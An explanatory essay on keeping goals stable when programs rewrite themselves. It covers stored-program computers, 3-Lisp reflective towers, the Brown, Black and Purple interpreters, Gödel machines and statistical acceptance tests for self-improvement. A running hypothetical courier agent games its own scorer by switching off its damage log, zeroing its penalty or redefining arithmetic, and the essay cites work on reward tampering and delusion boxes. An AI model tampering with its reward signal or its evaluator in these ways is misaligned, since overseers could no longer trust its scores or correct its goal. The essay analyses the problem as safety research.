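# What reflective and self-modifying programs teach about keeping goals stable under self-rewrite

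## Reflection, self-modification and what it means to keep a goal

A self-modifying program changes its own instructions while it runs. More broadly, a reflective program can inspect and change its own structure or the way the machine runs it. Self-modifying programs are as old as the modern computer, and languages designed for reflection followed around 1980. The people who built them mostly wanted to save memory, trace errors or make a language easier to extend. They seldom had to worry about whether a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that holds its goal, will keep that goal in later versions. Theorists, and more recently the builders of AI agents, have since taken up that question.

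The evidence on keeping goals stable under self-rewrite includes theorems about idealised agents, machine-checked proofs, old implementation reports and recent experiments, and much of it comes from people who were not thinking about goals. This section therefore first defines some terms and introduces one small example to apply them to.

### Instructions as data

Operators programmed ENIAC, an American electronic computer of the 1940s, by setting cables and switches by hand. In 1945 John von Neumann circulated a design for its successor, EDVAC, which would store instructions in the same electronic memory as numbers. A year later, *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, explained that one memory can hold both if every instruction has a numerical code and the machine can tell instructions from numbers. A program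 can then do arithmetic on its own instructions.

Early programs needed to change their own instructions. Suppose a program must add up a hundred numbers stored in memory cells 200 to 299. One instruction adds the contents of cell 200 to the total. Another then adds one to the address inside that instruction, so that on the next pass it fetches from cell 201. Code that overwrites its own instructions as it runs is called self-modifying code. Haigh, Priestley and Rope point out in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* that the 1945 design offered no other way to end a loop, branch on a condition or step through a table. The University of Manchester's *Stored-program Computers* (1997), a short account of the machine that ran there in 1948, gives self-alteration as the benefit people saw immediately.

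Designers soon added index registers (small counters that the machine adds to an address) and special instructions for branching, which removed most reasons for programs to alter their own instructions. According to Haigh and colleagues, programmers have for decades treated the practice as a serious breach of etiquette, though system software still depends on it. A loader, for example, has to write other programs into memory.

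Von Neumann's 1945 design also restricted self-modification. One bit in each 32-bit word marked the word as instruction or data. When a program wrote to an instruction word, the machine would replace only the address and leave the operation alone, so an "add" stayed an "add". This is an early example of an invariant, a property that must hold before and after every change, and the hardware would have enforced it. The invariant guaranteed rather little, because a program whose operations are all intact can still fetch the wrong numbers or jump to the wrong place. Later designs, including the one from von Neumann's own group, dropped the restriction.

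### Inspecting a program and changing it

The adding loop contains no description of itself. Its programmer knew in advance which cell to alter and wrote an instruction to alter it. Reflection is the more general ability of a program to inspect and change its own structure or the way it is run. Demers and Malenfant (1995), in *Reflection in logic, functional and object-oriented programming*, use a definition that divides reflection into introspection, in which a program observes its own state, and intercession, in which it modifies that state or can "alter its own interpretation or meaning". Both require the language to reify the relevant part of the running program, which means turning something normally hidden, such as its pending work, into data the program can handle. Introspection alone doesn't change the program, so the concern about goals is almost entirely about intercession.

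Maes's *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987) added a condition that separates reflection from mere self-description. A reflective system must be causally connected to its representation of itself, so that a change to either one changes the other. Maes illustrates causal connection with a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position as data. If someone pushes the arm, the data change, and if the program changes the data, the arm moves. A printout of a program's code describes the program accurately but lacks this connection, because writing on the printout doesn't change the program.

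This separates the base level, which is the code that does the task, from the meta-level, which is the code that runs, watches or changes the base level. The two can be closely mixed, as they were in MYCIN, an early medical program that reasoned with hand-written rules. Most of its rules drew conclusions from facts about the patient. Maes's *Computational reflection* reproduces one that instead depended on the program's own knowledge. It concluded that no factors were interfering with the patient's bleeding if the program had no record of any. The rule gave sensible answers only because the interpreter (the program that read the rules and carried them out) contained special code that held such rules back until the ordinary ones had failed. Without that code, MYCIN could have concluded that there were no such factors before checking for any, even with every rule unchanged.

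### A courier program and its goal

Consider a program that runs a parcel service and has three parts. The worker plans the routes. The scorer takes two numbers from the worker's log and computes

$$\text{score} = \text{delivered} - 5 \times \text{damaged}.$$

The editor may rewrite any of the three parts, including itself. If the vans deliver 40 parcels in a day and 4 of them arrive damaged, the score is 20.

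Real systems have similar parts. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving AI in terms of a persistent state, an updater that generates candidate changes, and an evaluator that guides the choice among them. These correspond fairly well to the worker, the editor and the scorer.

Now let the editor make some changes, and ask whether the courier has kept its goal. There are at least three things this could mean:

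- *Same text*: the characters that make up the scorer's code have not changed.
- *Same function*: for every pair of inputs, the scorer returns the number it would have returned before.
- *Same pursuit*: the whole system still acts to bring about the same outcome in the world, which here is parcels arriving unbroken.

People slide between these easily, and they come apart.

A scorer's text can stay the same while the function it computes changes. Suppose the courier runs in a language that lets a program redefine arithmetic. To speed up route planning, the editor adds a line to the worker that replaces ordinary multiplication with a faster version, which keeps only the last four binary digits of a product. The worker multiplies only small numbers, so its routes come out the same. But the scorer uses multiplication too. With 4 damaged parcels, 5 × 4 should be 20, but the fast version returns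 4, so the day scores 36 instead of 20 even though nobody has edited the scorer. On any day with three or fewer damaged parcels, the product fits in four digits and the score is right, so a week of such days wouldn't reveal the error. MYCIN's bleeding rule had the same weakness, since what it did depended on an interpreter that the rule's text never mentioned.

(The opposite also happens. If the editor rewrites the formula as delivered − damaged − 4 × damaged, the text is new and the function is identical, and a check that compares characters would throw out a harmless edit. For a formula this short, algebra settles the matter. No general procedure can decide, for any two programs, whether they compute the same function, so a check on function has to rely on a proof for the particular case or make do with tests.)

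A program can keep its scoring function unchanged and still stop pursuing its goal. Suppose the editor keeps any edit that raises the score, and tries one that stops the worker from logging damage. For the same day, the scorer now receives 40 and a damage count of 0, and returns 40, which is correct for those inputs. The formula penalises damage as before, but the vans can now take the cobbled shortcut that breaks things without lowering the score.

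Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction for agents that learn to maximise a numerical reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, they separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that function receives about the world. They give separate remedies for each because a remedy for one can fail to prevent the other. An extreme form of the second problem is the "delusion box", a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau in which an agent can alter its own observations to give itself the illusion of complete success. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reports that Ring and Orseau argue, without complete proofs, that several standard kinds of agent would choose to use the box.

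*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to test whether what a system pursues has changed. It defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects and it could learn of this. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. To test the courier, we could resurface a road so that it starts breaking parcels, give the system time to adjust, and see whether its routes change. The original courier should change its routes, but the edited one won't unless the road also affects how many parcels get through. The edited courier would still count as an agent of some sort, because it would respond to anything that changed the logged numbers.

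The answer also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat would carry on as before if someone rewired its heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent on their account, although the thermostat together with the people who design thermostats is. Similarly, a worker with fixed routes may not adapt to anything on its own but adapt quite well in combination with the editor. *Same pursuit* therefore has to be a claim about the whole system. Kenton and colleagues also list seven other definitions of an agent, from Dennett's, which includes whatever we can usefully understand as trying to achieve something, to much stricter ones that require planning and self-awareness.

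One could fairly object that the edit may not have changed the courier's goal. Perhaps the courier only ever pursued a high score, and unbroken parcels were a by-product of an accurate log. Its ordinary behaviour before the edit can't settle this, because the log matched what happened to the parcels. The objection seems right for some systems, so we need a reference point to judge whether a system still has the *same pursuit*. The natural one is the outcome the designers built the scorer to track. By that standard the courier has lost its goal, even if one prefers to say that the edit exposed a flaw that was there from the start.

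### Three questions for programs that mostly had no goals

Most reflective programs had nothing like the courier's scorer. Maes lists everyday uses of reflection such as performance statistics, debugging, tracing and self-optimisation, and observes that such computation does not directly solve problems in the outside world but keeps the rest of the program running smoothly. A tracing facility, for example, pursues no outcome, so it has no goal that a rewrite could change. Exceptions include Eurisko, a learning program that rewrote its own rules, and the language-model agents that now edit their own code. For those agents, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the central difficulty as checking that self-modifications improve later cycles without making the objective drift. But most work on reflective programs bears on goal stability only indirectly, in that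 it can help answer three questions: whether the self-reference ends, what a change preserves, and what checks the change.

The courier's editor can rewrite itself, but an interpreter must run it, and if the program can rewrite that interpreter too, something else must run the interpreter. 3-Lisp, a language from the early 1980s, was designed around this regress and treats every program as running under an endless stack of interpreters. In practice, Maes argues, a system can change itself only so far and still run, so there is always a kernel that it cannot make explicit and modifiable. Because no self-rewrite can change this kernel, it is an obvious place to put a goal or a safeguard, but not every kernel contains one. A kernel that only fetches and executes instructions will run a ruined scorer just as it runs a good one.

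What is preserved across a change is the question of invariants, and Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, gives it an abstract form. He argues that we can call a change a modification of *the same* system only if some structure survives it. In his model an update is an operator $U$ on system states. A property that makes the system count as the same one is a projector $\Pi$, an operator that picks out the part of a state with that property (so applying it twice is the same as applying it once, $\Pi^2 = \Pi$). The update preserves the property when

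$$U\Pi = \Pi U,$$

which means that $U$ never carries anything across the line between having the property and lacking it. Perrier's concern is with systems that can edit their own evaluators and validators, the machinery that draws such lines. There, he argues, no property need survive every operation the system can perform, and whether it is still the same system comes to depend on what an observer decides to hold fixed.

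The algebra is sound, but its result depends on which property $\Pi$ the modeller picks. An edit that changes the 5 to a 0 passes if $\Pi$ is "has a scorer" but fails if $\Pi$ is "computes delivered minus five times damaged". The edit that switches off the damage log passes under both. A report that a system preserved an invariant is therefore of very little use unless we know whether the invariant concerned text, function or pursuit, and in the older programming literature it almost never concerned pursuit.

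Reflective programs often had checks on changes. In one of Maes's examples, a knowledge base stores an employee's salary along with a procedure that runs before anyone alters it and tests whether the requester has permission and whether the new figure is reasonable. This works as long as nothing can alter the procedure. The courier has no such protection. Suppose the editor proposes changing the 5 to a 0 and compares the two versions, scoring each with its own scorer. On the day with 4 damaged parcels, the old version gets 20 and the new one gets 40, so the edit goes through. If the editor uses the old scorer for both, both get 20 and the edit gains nothing.

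Using the old scorer to judge changes is therefore an improvement, but a limited one. Gong and colleagues warn that evaluators can drift as the system revises them, and that a fixed evaluator with a blind spot can select bad changes round after round. The courier's original scorer has such a blind spot, because it too returns 40 when the damage log is switched off.

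## How an interpreter written in its own language avoids infinite regress

Brian Cantwell Smith designed and built 3-Lisp for his 1982 PhD thesis. It is a dialect of Lisp, and Lisp programs are nested lists. For example, `(- 40 (* 5 4))` multiplies 5 by 4 and subtracts the result from 40. Lists are also Lisp's ordinary form of data, so a Lisp program can easily read and run other Lisp programs, and people had long written Lisp interpreters in Lisp itself, usually called meta-circular interpreters. Such an interpreter normally serves only to explain the language. The machine runs programs through a separate, hidden interpreter, so editing the meta-circular one doesn't change how they run.

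*The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières and Smith, 1984) explains that a 3-Lisp program behaves exactly as if a short interpreter written in 3-Lisp were running it. The program can add its own code to that interpreter, and the added code takes effect. But the interpreter is also a 3-Lisp program, so another copy must run it, and a further copy must run that one. In an earlier draft, des Rivières (1983) considers writing the interpreter in a second language instead. Programs could then reflect on how they run, but their reflective code would be in the second language, and reflecting on that code would take a third. Smith accepted the endless stack of interpreters, which became known as the reflective tower.

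In the 3-Lisp tower, the user's program runs at level 0, its interpreter at level 1, the interpreter's interpreter at level 2, and so on without end. Finite towers are common. For example, a Lisp program may run under an interpreter in machine code, which runs under microcode inside the processor. The tower stops there because the hardware runs the microcode directly.

### What a reflective procedure receives

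Programs reach into the tower through reflective procedures. When 3-Lisp comes to an ordinary procedure call, it works out the arguments and passes their values to the procedure. A reflective procedure instead runs one level up, as part of the interpreter, and receives the three things the interpreter was working with:

- The *expression* is the text of the arguments as the programmer wrote them, so `(* 5 4)` and not 20.
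- The *environment* is the table that gives each variable its current value.
- The *continuation* is a function that stands for all the work still to come. While the interpreter computes `(* 5 4)` inside `(- 40 (* 5 4))`, the continuation amounts to "subtract this from 40 and print the answer".

Reflective procedures let a program define its own control constructs. `IF`, for example, can't be an ordinary procedure, because 3-Lisp would then compute both branches before choosing one. As a reflective procedure, `IF` interprets the condition in the environment it received, picks a branch, and interprets only that branch with the original continuation.

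A reflective procedure can also ignore its continuation. Des Rivières and Smith define one called `QUIT`, which returns the word DONE without passing it to the continuation. If the user types `(quit)` at the level-1 prompt, the level-1 interpreter terminates and the level-2 prompt appears. If the user then types `(+ 2 (quit))`, the level-2 interpreter terminates too, and the addition never happens.

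### Why almost every level can be skipped

Taken literally, this design needs infinitely many interpreters running at once. But if the user's program contains no reflective procedures, only level 1 processes the user's expressions. Level 2 and every level above it process the text of the standard interpreter.

Des Rivières and Smith use *kernel* for the part of the interpreter's text that it needs to run a copy of itself. They call a level *boring* if it processes only kernel expressions. A program's *degree of introspection*, $D$, is the smallest $m$ such that every level above $m$ is boring. An ordinary program has $D = 1$. If the user writes a reflective procedure, its body runs at level 1, so level 2 has to process user code and $D = 2$. If that body calls another user-written reflective procedure, $D = 3$.

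Suppose a processor $G$, written in some conventional way, can run any program with $D = 1$. This is a modest requirement, since 3-Lisp without user-written reflective procedures is a fairly conventional language. To run a program with $D = 2$, we have $G$ run the standard interpreter, which in turn runs the program. Relative to $G$, the interpreter is the level-0 program, so every level's number drops by one and the degree is 1. In general, an interpreter running a program of degree $n$ is itself a program of degree $n - 1$, so a program of degree $n$ needs $n - 1$ real copies of the interpreter between it and $G$.

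We usually can't tell a program's degree without running it. We can start by assuming $D = 1$ and, whenever $G$ meets a user-written reflective procedure that it can't handle, start again with one more copy of the interpreter in between. (If the program has already acted on the outside world, $G$ can replay a record of its inputs and outputs.) This works for every program of finite degree. A program that climbs forever has no finite degree and will never finish, which des Rivières and Smith treat as no worse than a recursive procedure that never stops. The language itself therefore avoids infinite regress, although a user can still write a program that causes one.

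Starting again is wasteful, and the actual implementation changes levels in the middle of a run. This requires $G$ to produce the state of a level that has never run. According to des Rivières (1984), in a solo draft of the same paper, this is possible because the interpreter's main procedures call one another only as their last step, so the calls leave no unfinished work. A level that has run only the standard interpreter therefore still has the continuation it started with.

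$G$ also needs to shift back down, because each extra layer of interpretation typically slows a program by a factor of ten or more. It shifts down when it detects that it is running the standard interpreter's own code again. User code at the higher level may have planted what des Rivières and Smith call a "time bomb", something that takes effect later, so $G$ stores the higher level's continuation before leaving. That continuation can't act until the level below returns a result to it, and $G$ shifts up again whenever that happens. To record the state of the whole tower, des Rivières and Smith keep only the number of the highest level reached so far and a finite list of continuations for the levels below it.

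### A program of degree 2

Suppose the courier's editor adds a reflective procedure that ignores its arguments and passes 0 to the continuation:

```
(define SKIP
  (lambda reflect [args env cont] (cont '0)))
```

The editor then wraps the penalty in `skip`, so for 40 delivered parcels and 4 damaged ones, the scorer evaluates `(- 40 (skip (* 5 4)))`.

1. $G$ begins by running this directly, doing the work of level 1. Subtraction is an ordinary procedure, and 40 is already a number.
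2. $G$ reaches `(skip (* 5 4))` and finds a reflective procedure that is not part of the standard interpreter. The body of `SKIP` has to run at level 1, so $G$ must now do the work of level 2.
3. $G$ shifts up. It turns its own state into data, namely the unprocessed text `(* 5 4)`, the environment, and the continuation "subtract this from 40 and print the answer". It gives level 2 the standard starting continuation and runs the body of `SKIP`.
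4. The body passes 0 to the continuation it received. This continuation is the standard interpreter's own code, so $G$ stores level 2's continuation, shifts down, and finishes the subtraction. The answer is 40.

The implementation created level 2 for only one procedure call and never created level 3. The damage penalty is gone even though the implementation did everything correctly.

An implementation is correct if it carries out the same computation as a tower of $n$ levels in the limit as $n$ grows. The argument is by induction. Adding a level leaves the computation unchanged and raises by one the degree the system can handle. The base case is $G$, and des Rivières and Smith note that $G$ needs its own specification, independent of the tower. The interpreter's text can't provide one, because it handles a primitive operation such as addition by performing the same addition one level up,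 where another copy of the interpreter does the same. This never defines addition, but it works in practice because $G$ performs the addition itself.

*3-lisp*, a write-up of a recent port, describes retyping about 2,000 lines of code from the appendix of Smith's thesis and getting them to run on a current Lisp system after a few changes. The published explanation simplifies the language by leaving out operations that overwrite existing structures, which matter for self-rewrite. In the solo draft, des Rivières pretends that 3-Lisp has no such operations and refers readers to the language's manual for an implementation that handles them. Lasting changes to a running interpreter are harder to handle, and later work had to deal with them.

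### The tower as an equation

Explaining a reflective tower with 3-Lisp code is a little circular, because the reader must already understand reflective towers. In *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, Wand and Friedman (1988) set out to describe one without using reflection. Their language, Brown, keeps the expression, environment and continuation and adds a *metacontinuation*, which holds the state of all the levels above the current one.

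A metacontinuation works like a list. Its first entry is the continuation waiting one level up, and the rest is the metacontinuation for the levels above that. Brown moves up a level by removing the first entry and moves down by adding the current continuation to the front.

Each level starts with a loop that reads what the user types, runs it, prints the result, and repeats. If $R_n$ is the loop for level $n$, then the tower from level $n$ upwards is

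$$T_n = (R_n,\; T_{n+1}).$$

Without the level numbers, this becomes $T = (R, T)$. Such a $T$ is a *fixpoint*, a value that an operation leaves unchanged. Here the operation is putting another $R$ on the front. An endless list of ones is also a fixpoint, since adding a one to the front gives the same list. The lambda calculus, the mathematical theory of functions behind Lisp, has a standard construction for fixpoints. A computer can wait to work out each entry until something takes it off the list.

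Wand and Friedman demonstrate the tower with a procedure called `jump`, which returns the text of its argument and ignores its continuation. When the system starts, it passes a greeting to $R_0$, which prints it and shows the level-0 prompt. The metacontinuation is now $T_1$. The user types `(jump foo)`. Brown takes $R_1$ off the metacontinuation and runs the body of `jump` at level 1. The body returns `foo`, and since `jump` ignored level 0's continuation, the value goes to $R_1$, which prints `1:: foo` and shows the level-1 prompt. The metacontinuation is now $T_2$. Typing `(jump bar)` then prints `2:: bar` and leaves the user at level 2, and `(jump baz)` prints `3:: baz` and leaves the user at level 3. At the start of the session, levels 1 to 3 existed only as an unexpanded equation.

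A well-defined tower can still be hard to predict. In another of their sessions, a program captures the continuation of the level-0 loop and calls it twice while building a pair of values. The user then types an exit command at level 0, expecting to reach level 1, but ends up at level 0 again. The exit supplies only the pair's first value, so the code building the pair at level 1 calls the continuation a second time, which restarts the level-0 loop.

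Brown programs can't access the metacontinuation as data, so reflection does not reach that part of the system. Wand and Friedman looked at a version without it, which would have suited Smith's approach better. They found that in every standard model of the lambda calculus, the value of the equation for the tower then represents a computation that never produces a result. Removing the unreachable part of a reflective system can therefore leave a definition that looks sensible but has no content. Wand and Friedman's result covers only one formulation, so it doesn't prove that every reflective system needs such a part.

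### What 3-Lisp programs cannot reach

3-Lisp hides rather more than that. Des Rivières lists four things that its interpreter doesn't expose:

- the detection and handling of errors
- input and output
- the memory that holds the program's data structures
- garbage collection, which reclaims memory no longer in use

About 35 primitive procedures do most of this, and Smith deliberately left an explanation of what they do out of the interpreter's text. His interpreter describes how variables get their values and the order in which things happen, provided there are no errors. Someone could write an interpreter that also described errors or memory, but it would define a different language and need a different implementation. What a reflective program can learn about itself therefore depends on which description its designers chose to build in. In the courier example, a 3-Lisp program could inspect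 every step by which the scorer turns the damage log into a number, but it could not find out from the tower how the entries got into the log.

Wand and Friedman, following Smith, point out that a 3-Lisp program can detect essentially all of the interpreter's text. Any edit to the interpreter, even renaming a variable, therefore produces a different language, because some program could detect the change and behave differently. This makes it harder to separate changes to the interpreter's text from changes to its function. We would normally call a renaming harmless because it leaves the function unchanged, but that is true only if nothing else in the system reads the names.

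### Letting programs alter the evaluator

In Brown and the similar language Blond, the interpreter is a single function. A program can use it and add constructs alongside it, but can't replace any of its parts. *Duplication and Partial Evaluation* (Asai, Matsuoka and Yonezawa, 1996) presented Black, in which the interpreter is a collection of separate functions that programs can replace while they run. One function looks up variables, another handles `if`, and a main function called `base-eval` decides which of the others to use. In an example from *Reflection in Direct Style* (Asai, 2011), the user saves the old `base-eval` and installs a new one that prints each expression before passing it to the old one. After that, `(* 2 (+ 1 4))` still returns 10, but Black first prints seven lines, one for the whole expression and one for each piece of it.

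Replacing parts of a running interpreter brings back the regress in a practical form. If every interpreter function can be changed, another interpreter must run it, and that interpreter must be changeable too. One earlier system ran interpreters on top of one another, which made it very slow and fixed the number of levels in advance. Black instead starts with every interpreter function compiled, so the machine executes it directly. Wherever one of these functions calls another, a small piece of code called a hook checks whether the user has replaced the function being called. If not, the compiled version runs at full speed. If so, Black uses the interpreter one level up to run the user's version. Black adds levels as programs need them. It loads three at the start, and in Asai and colleagues' sample session it loads a fourth when the user changes `base-eval`.

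This design gives up some reflective power. Suppose a user changes the level-2 interpreter, two levels above the program, to print every procedure call made at level 1. In a true infinite tower, this would print every call the level-1 interpreter made while running the user's program. In Black it prints nothing, because the level-1 functions are compiled and no level-2 interpreter is running them. A program can replace a compiled function but can't change how it works inside. Changes to the level-2 interpreter affect only code that the user has put at level 1.

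*Collapsing Towers of Interpreters* (Amin and Rompf, 2018) presents Purple, a language that closely follows Black. In Purple, a program can be recompiled after the user changes the interpreter, so altered rules no longer force it to run slowly. Purple runs on an existing code-generation library for the Scala language, so its tower of interpreters also rests on an ordinary program.

In all of these systems, the regress ends because some other machinery runs a fixed core, and levels above that core are created only when a program uses them. I put a lot of weight on this result because it rests on published, working code, although metaobject systems can still loop forever if their designers don't provide a stopping point. The result concerns only whether a program that can change its interpreter has a definite behaviour, not whether that behaviour is good.

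In Black, for example, the courier's editor could replace the function that looks up variables with one that returns 0 for the name `damaged`. This would change what the scorer computes without touching its text, as the faster multiplication did. Every level of the tower would be as well defined as before.

The designers could have prevented this edit, because they choose where the hooks go, and users can't replace a function that other code calls without a hook. But the editor could also remove the damage penalty by replacing the function that applies procedures to their arguments, so that multiplying anything by 5 gives 0. Making part of the interpreter unchangeable rules out certain edits, but the courier's goal depends on the combined effect of the edits that are still possible. It also doesn't resolve the regress of trust that arises when each version of a reasoner has to justify trusting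 the next.

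## Rewrites accepted only with a proof

An editor that had to prove an edit was good before making it would be much harder to fool than the courier's editor, which relies on one day's score. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth more than carrying on unchanged. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 theorems used formulas that refer to themselves.

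### The solver, the searcher and the axioms

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The solver acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher generates pairs, each made up of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof that the rewrite helps. A string of bits $s(t)$ holds everything in memory at time $t$, including both programs, and $Env(t)$ is the state of the environment. The utility function is typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, $T$:

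$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward that arrives as an input at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over how the environment reacts. Proof search uses up steps of the same finite lifetime, so $u$ accounts for the time it takes.

To prove anything about its own future, the searcher needs axioms. Besides ordinary arithmetic and probability theory, they describe:

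- the hardware, for example that the instruction pointer goes up by one each cycle unless the program jumps
- the rewards, and what each operation costs
- the environment, as far as the designers know it
- the initial contents of memory, which include the searcher's own code
- the utility function

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own text. The proof searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something it has just read from memory, so it cannot add an invalid step.

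The searcher is looking for a proof of one particular kind of statement, the target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\textit{switchbit}(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (\textit{switchbit}(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The switchbit is one bit of memory that determines whether the machine runs the candidate rewrite at time $t_1$ (if the bit is 1) or keeps its current software and goes on searching (if it is 0). The symbol $\oplus$ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". Checking and switching take time, so $t_1$ must be slightly in the future, and the machine drops the proof if it can't set the bit before then. Otherwise it sets the bit, waits for $t_1$ to pass and hands control to the rewrite, which may overwrite everything except parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

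The searcher only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's own subroutines and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to install.

The initial searcher looks for proofs by running proof-writing programs, giving each program $w$ a share of the time proportional to its prior probability $P(w)$. If program $w$ would find the proof in $f$ steps, the search needs at most on the order of $f / P(w)$ steps. The factor $1/P(w)$ doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, so Schmidhuber can call the search optimal in its order of complexity. But in a language with ten instructions, a proof-writing program 30 instructions long has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and the search takes up to $10^{30}$ times as long as that program would alone. A later rewrite could reduce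 this factor, but the machine has to find its first rewrite with the initial searcher.

### What the global optimality theorem assumes

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem justifies accepting the first rewrite that passes, even though the searcher might find a better one later. If the axioms are consistent and can express the utility function, running a rewrite for which the target theorem has been proved has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. This is because the alternative, leaving the switchbit at 0, includes everything the searcher would go on to find. If waiting had higher utility, the target theorem would be false. The same reasoning applies to the worry that a harmless first rewrite might lead to a ruinous second one, because the utility of the first already includes whatever follows from it.

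A rewrite is therefore "globally optimal" if making it now is better than waiting, given the machine's searcher and remaining lifetime, even if a better program exists.

The argument also needs more than consistency, because consistent axioms can still be false. If the courier's axioms wrongly stated that the cobbled shortcut was smooth, a Gödel machine could prove, without contradiction, that sending every van over it was optimal. The theorem holds in the real world only if what the axioms imply about the two alternatives is true.

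The Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves a target theorem. He replies that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either. That seems wrong for most engineering, where people adopt improvements after testing them and never look for a proof.

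### Changing the utility function

Schmidhuber's machine may rewrite any part of its software, including its utility function and its target theorem. The new versions must be provably better according to the old ones.

Suppose the courier were a Gödel machine and considered changing the 5 in its scorer to a 0. Its successor would count only deliveries and might deliver 44 parcels a day with 8 damaged. The new scorer would give that 44, but the old one would give it $44 - 5 \times 8 = 4$, well below the courier's current score of 20, so the change would be rejected. The earlier version of the editor accepted this change because it scored each version by that version's own standard.

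Requiring a proof doesn't guarantee that the old utility function survives. If the axioms implied that padded crates would prevent all damage for the rest of the machine's life, removing the penalty for damage would save a little computing time without making damage more likely. The rewrite would then score higher under the old function, and the machine would accept it. Its behaviour would still score highly under the old function, to the extent that the axioms are right about the crates. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, with $\geq$ in place of $>$, under which the machine accepts any rewrite that provably doesn't lower expected utility. Anything that the utility function leaves out could then change freely.

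The standard utility function has a more serious weakness, because it adds up rewards that arrive as inputs. If the courier's reward comes from the damage log, and the axioms imply that switching off the log raises the total, then that rewrite satisfies the target theorem. The proof would be perfectly valid. Schmidhuber himself notes that where repeating one action forever brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, proof searcher included. Requiring a proof protects the courier against rewrites that serve its utility function badly, and does nothing about a utility function that tracks the wrong thing. (Everitt and colleagues later proved a theorem about agents that, like this one, judge possible futures by their current utility function.)

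### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on turning the design into software, and the two presented this work in a conference paper, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the mathematics of safe AI, interviewed him about the state of the project in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He considered the problem of letting a program inspect and change itself at any moment solved. His system, Sleight, divides its work into tiny blocks and can interrupt itself between any two, which gives it about 50 million opportunities a second on a desktop computer. It has one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, much like the metacontinuation in Brown, and Steunebrink called the result a "reflective bungalow".

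He had not finished the part that would make Sleight a Gödel machine. That part required writing, inside a program that Sleight runs, a formal description of how Sleight runs programs. An automated theorem prover would then have to reason about code that included the prover itself, while that code was running on limited resources.

A Sleight process can cripple itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine it runs on. So the practical version of the Gödel machine had a fixed core, whereas Schmidhuber's argument that the Gödel machine is superior to earlier designs depends on all of its software being modifiable.

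Builders have since mostly dropped the proof requirement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews self-improving systems built on language models and finds that practical ones have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical approximations. Several still use the name. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests rewritten versions of itself on benchmarks, and the Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well a version's descendants will do.

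### Statistical certificates

A looser rule is to demand strong evidence for each rewrite and keep count of how often the evidence might mislead. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, freeze the current version and a candidate, run both on the same freshly drawn tasks, and record each difference in score, $X_i$, as a number between −1 and 1. Their test works like a series of bets on the candidate. A gambler starts with one unit of money and always stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of what is left, so after $n$ tasks the gambler has

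$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i).$$

(The full test averages over several values of $\lambda$.) If the candidate is no better than the current version, these bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever turning one unit into $1/\alpha$ units is at most $\alpha$. The machine accepts the $k$th candidate it tests only if $E_n$ reaches $1/\alpha_k$. If the $\alpha_k$ sum to at most $\delta$, the chance of ever accepting a rewrite that is no improvement is at most $\delta$, however many candidates the machine tests. One suitable schedule is $\alpha_k = \delta / [k(k+1)]$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the gambler's money must grow 40-fold for the machine to accept the first candidate, 120-fold for the second and 2,200-fold for the tenth.

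In one experiment, the program adjusted a setting in a numerical integration routine. When it accepted whatever looked better on eight trial tasks, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that made things worse. With the certificate, none did, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test on each candidate, with no overall error budget, also made no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations, so the budget showed no benefit in this experiment. In another experiment, an image classifier gained 11.9 percentage points by retraining at a lower learning rate and replaced its parent. The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in 25,000 fresh comparisons, so it was not adopted.

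Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, set a less strict requirement, limiting the expected share of accepted updates that lose at least a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Each acceptance loosens the standard for the next test, so the system can keep accepting updates for longer. Across three benchmarks and two language models, the share of accepted updates that were actually inferior averaged 2.78%, compared with 45.59% for a rule that accepts any higher validation score. However, ten updates that each lose slightly less than $\varepsilon$ can together lose almost $10\varepsilon$ without violating the guarantee.

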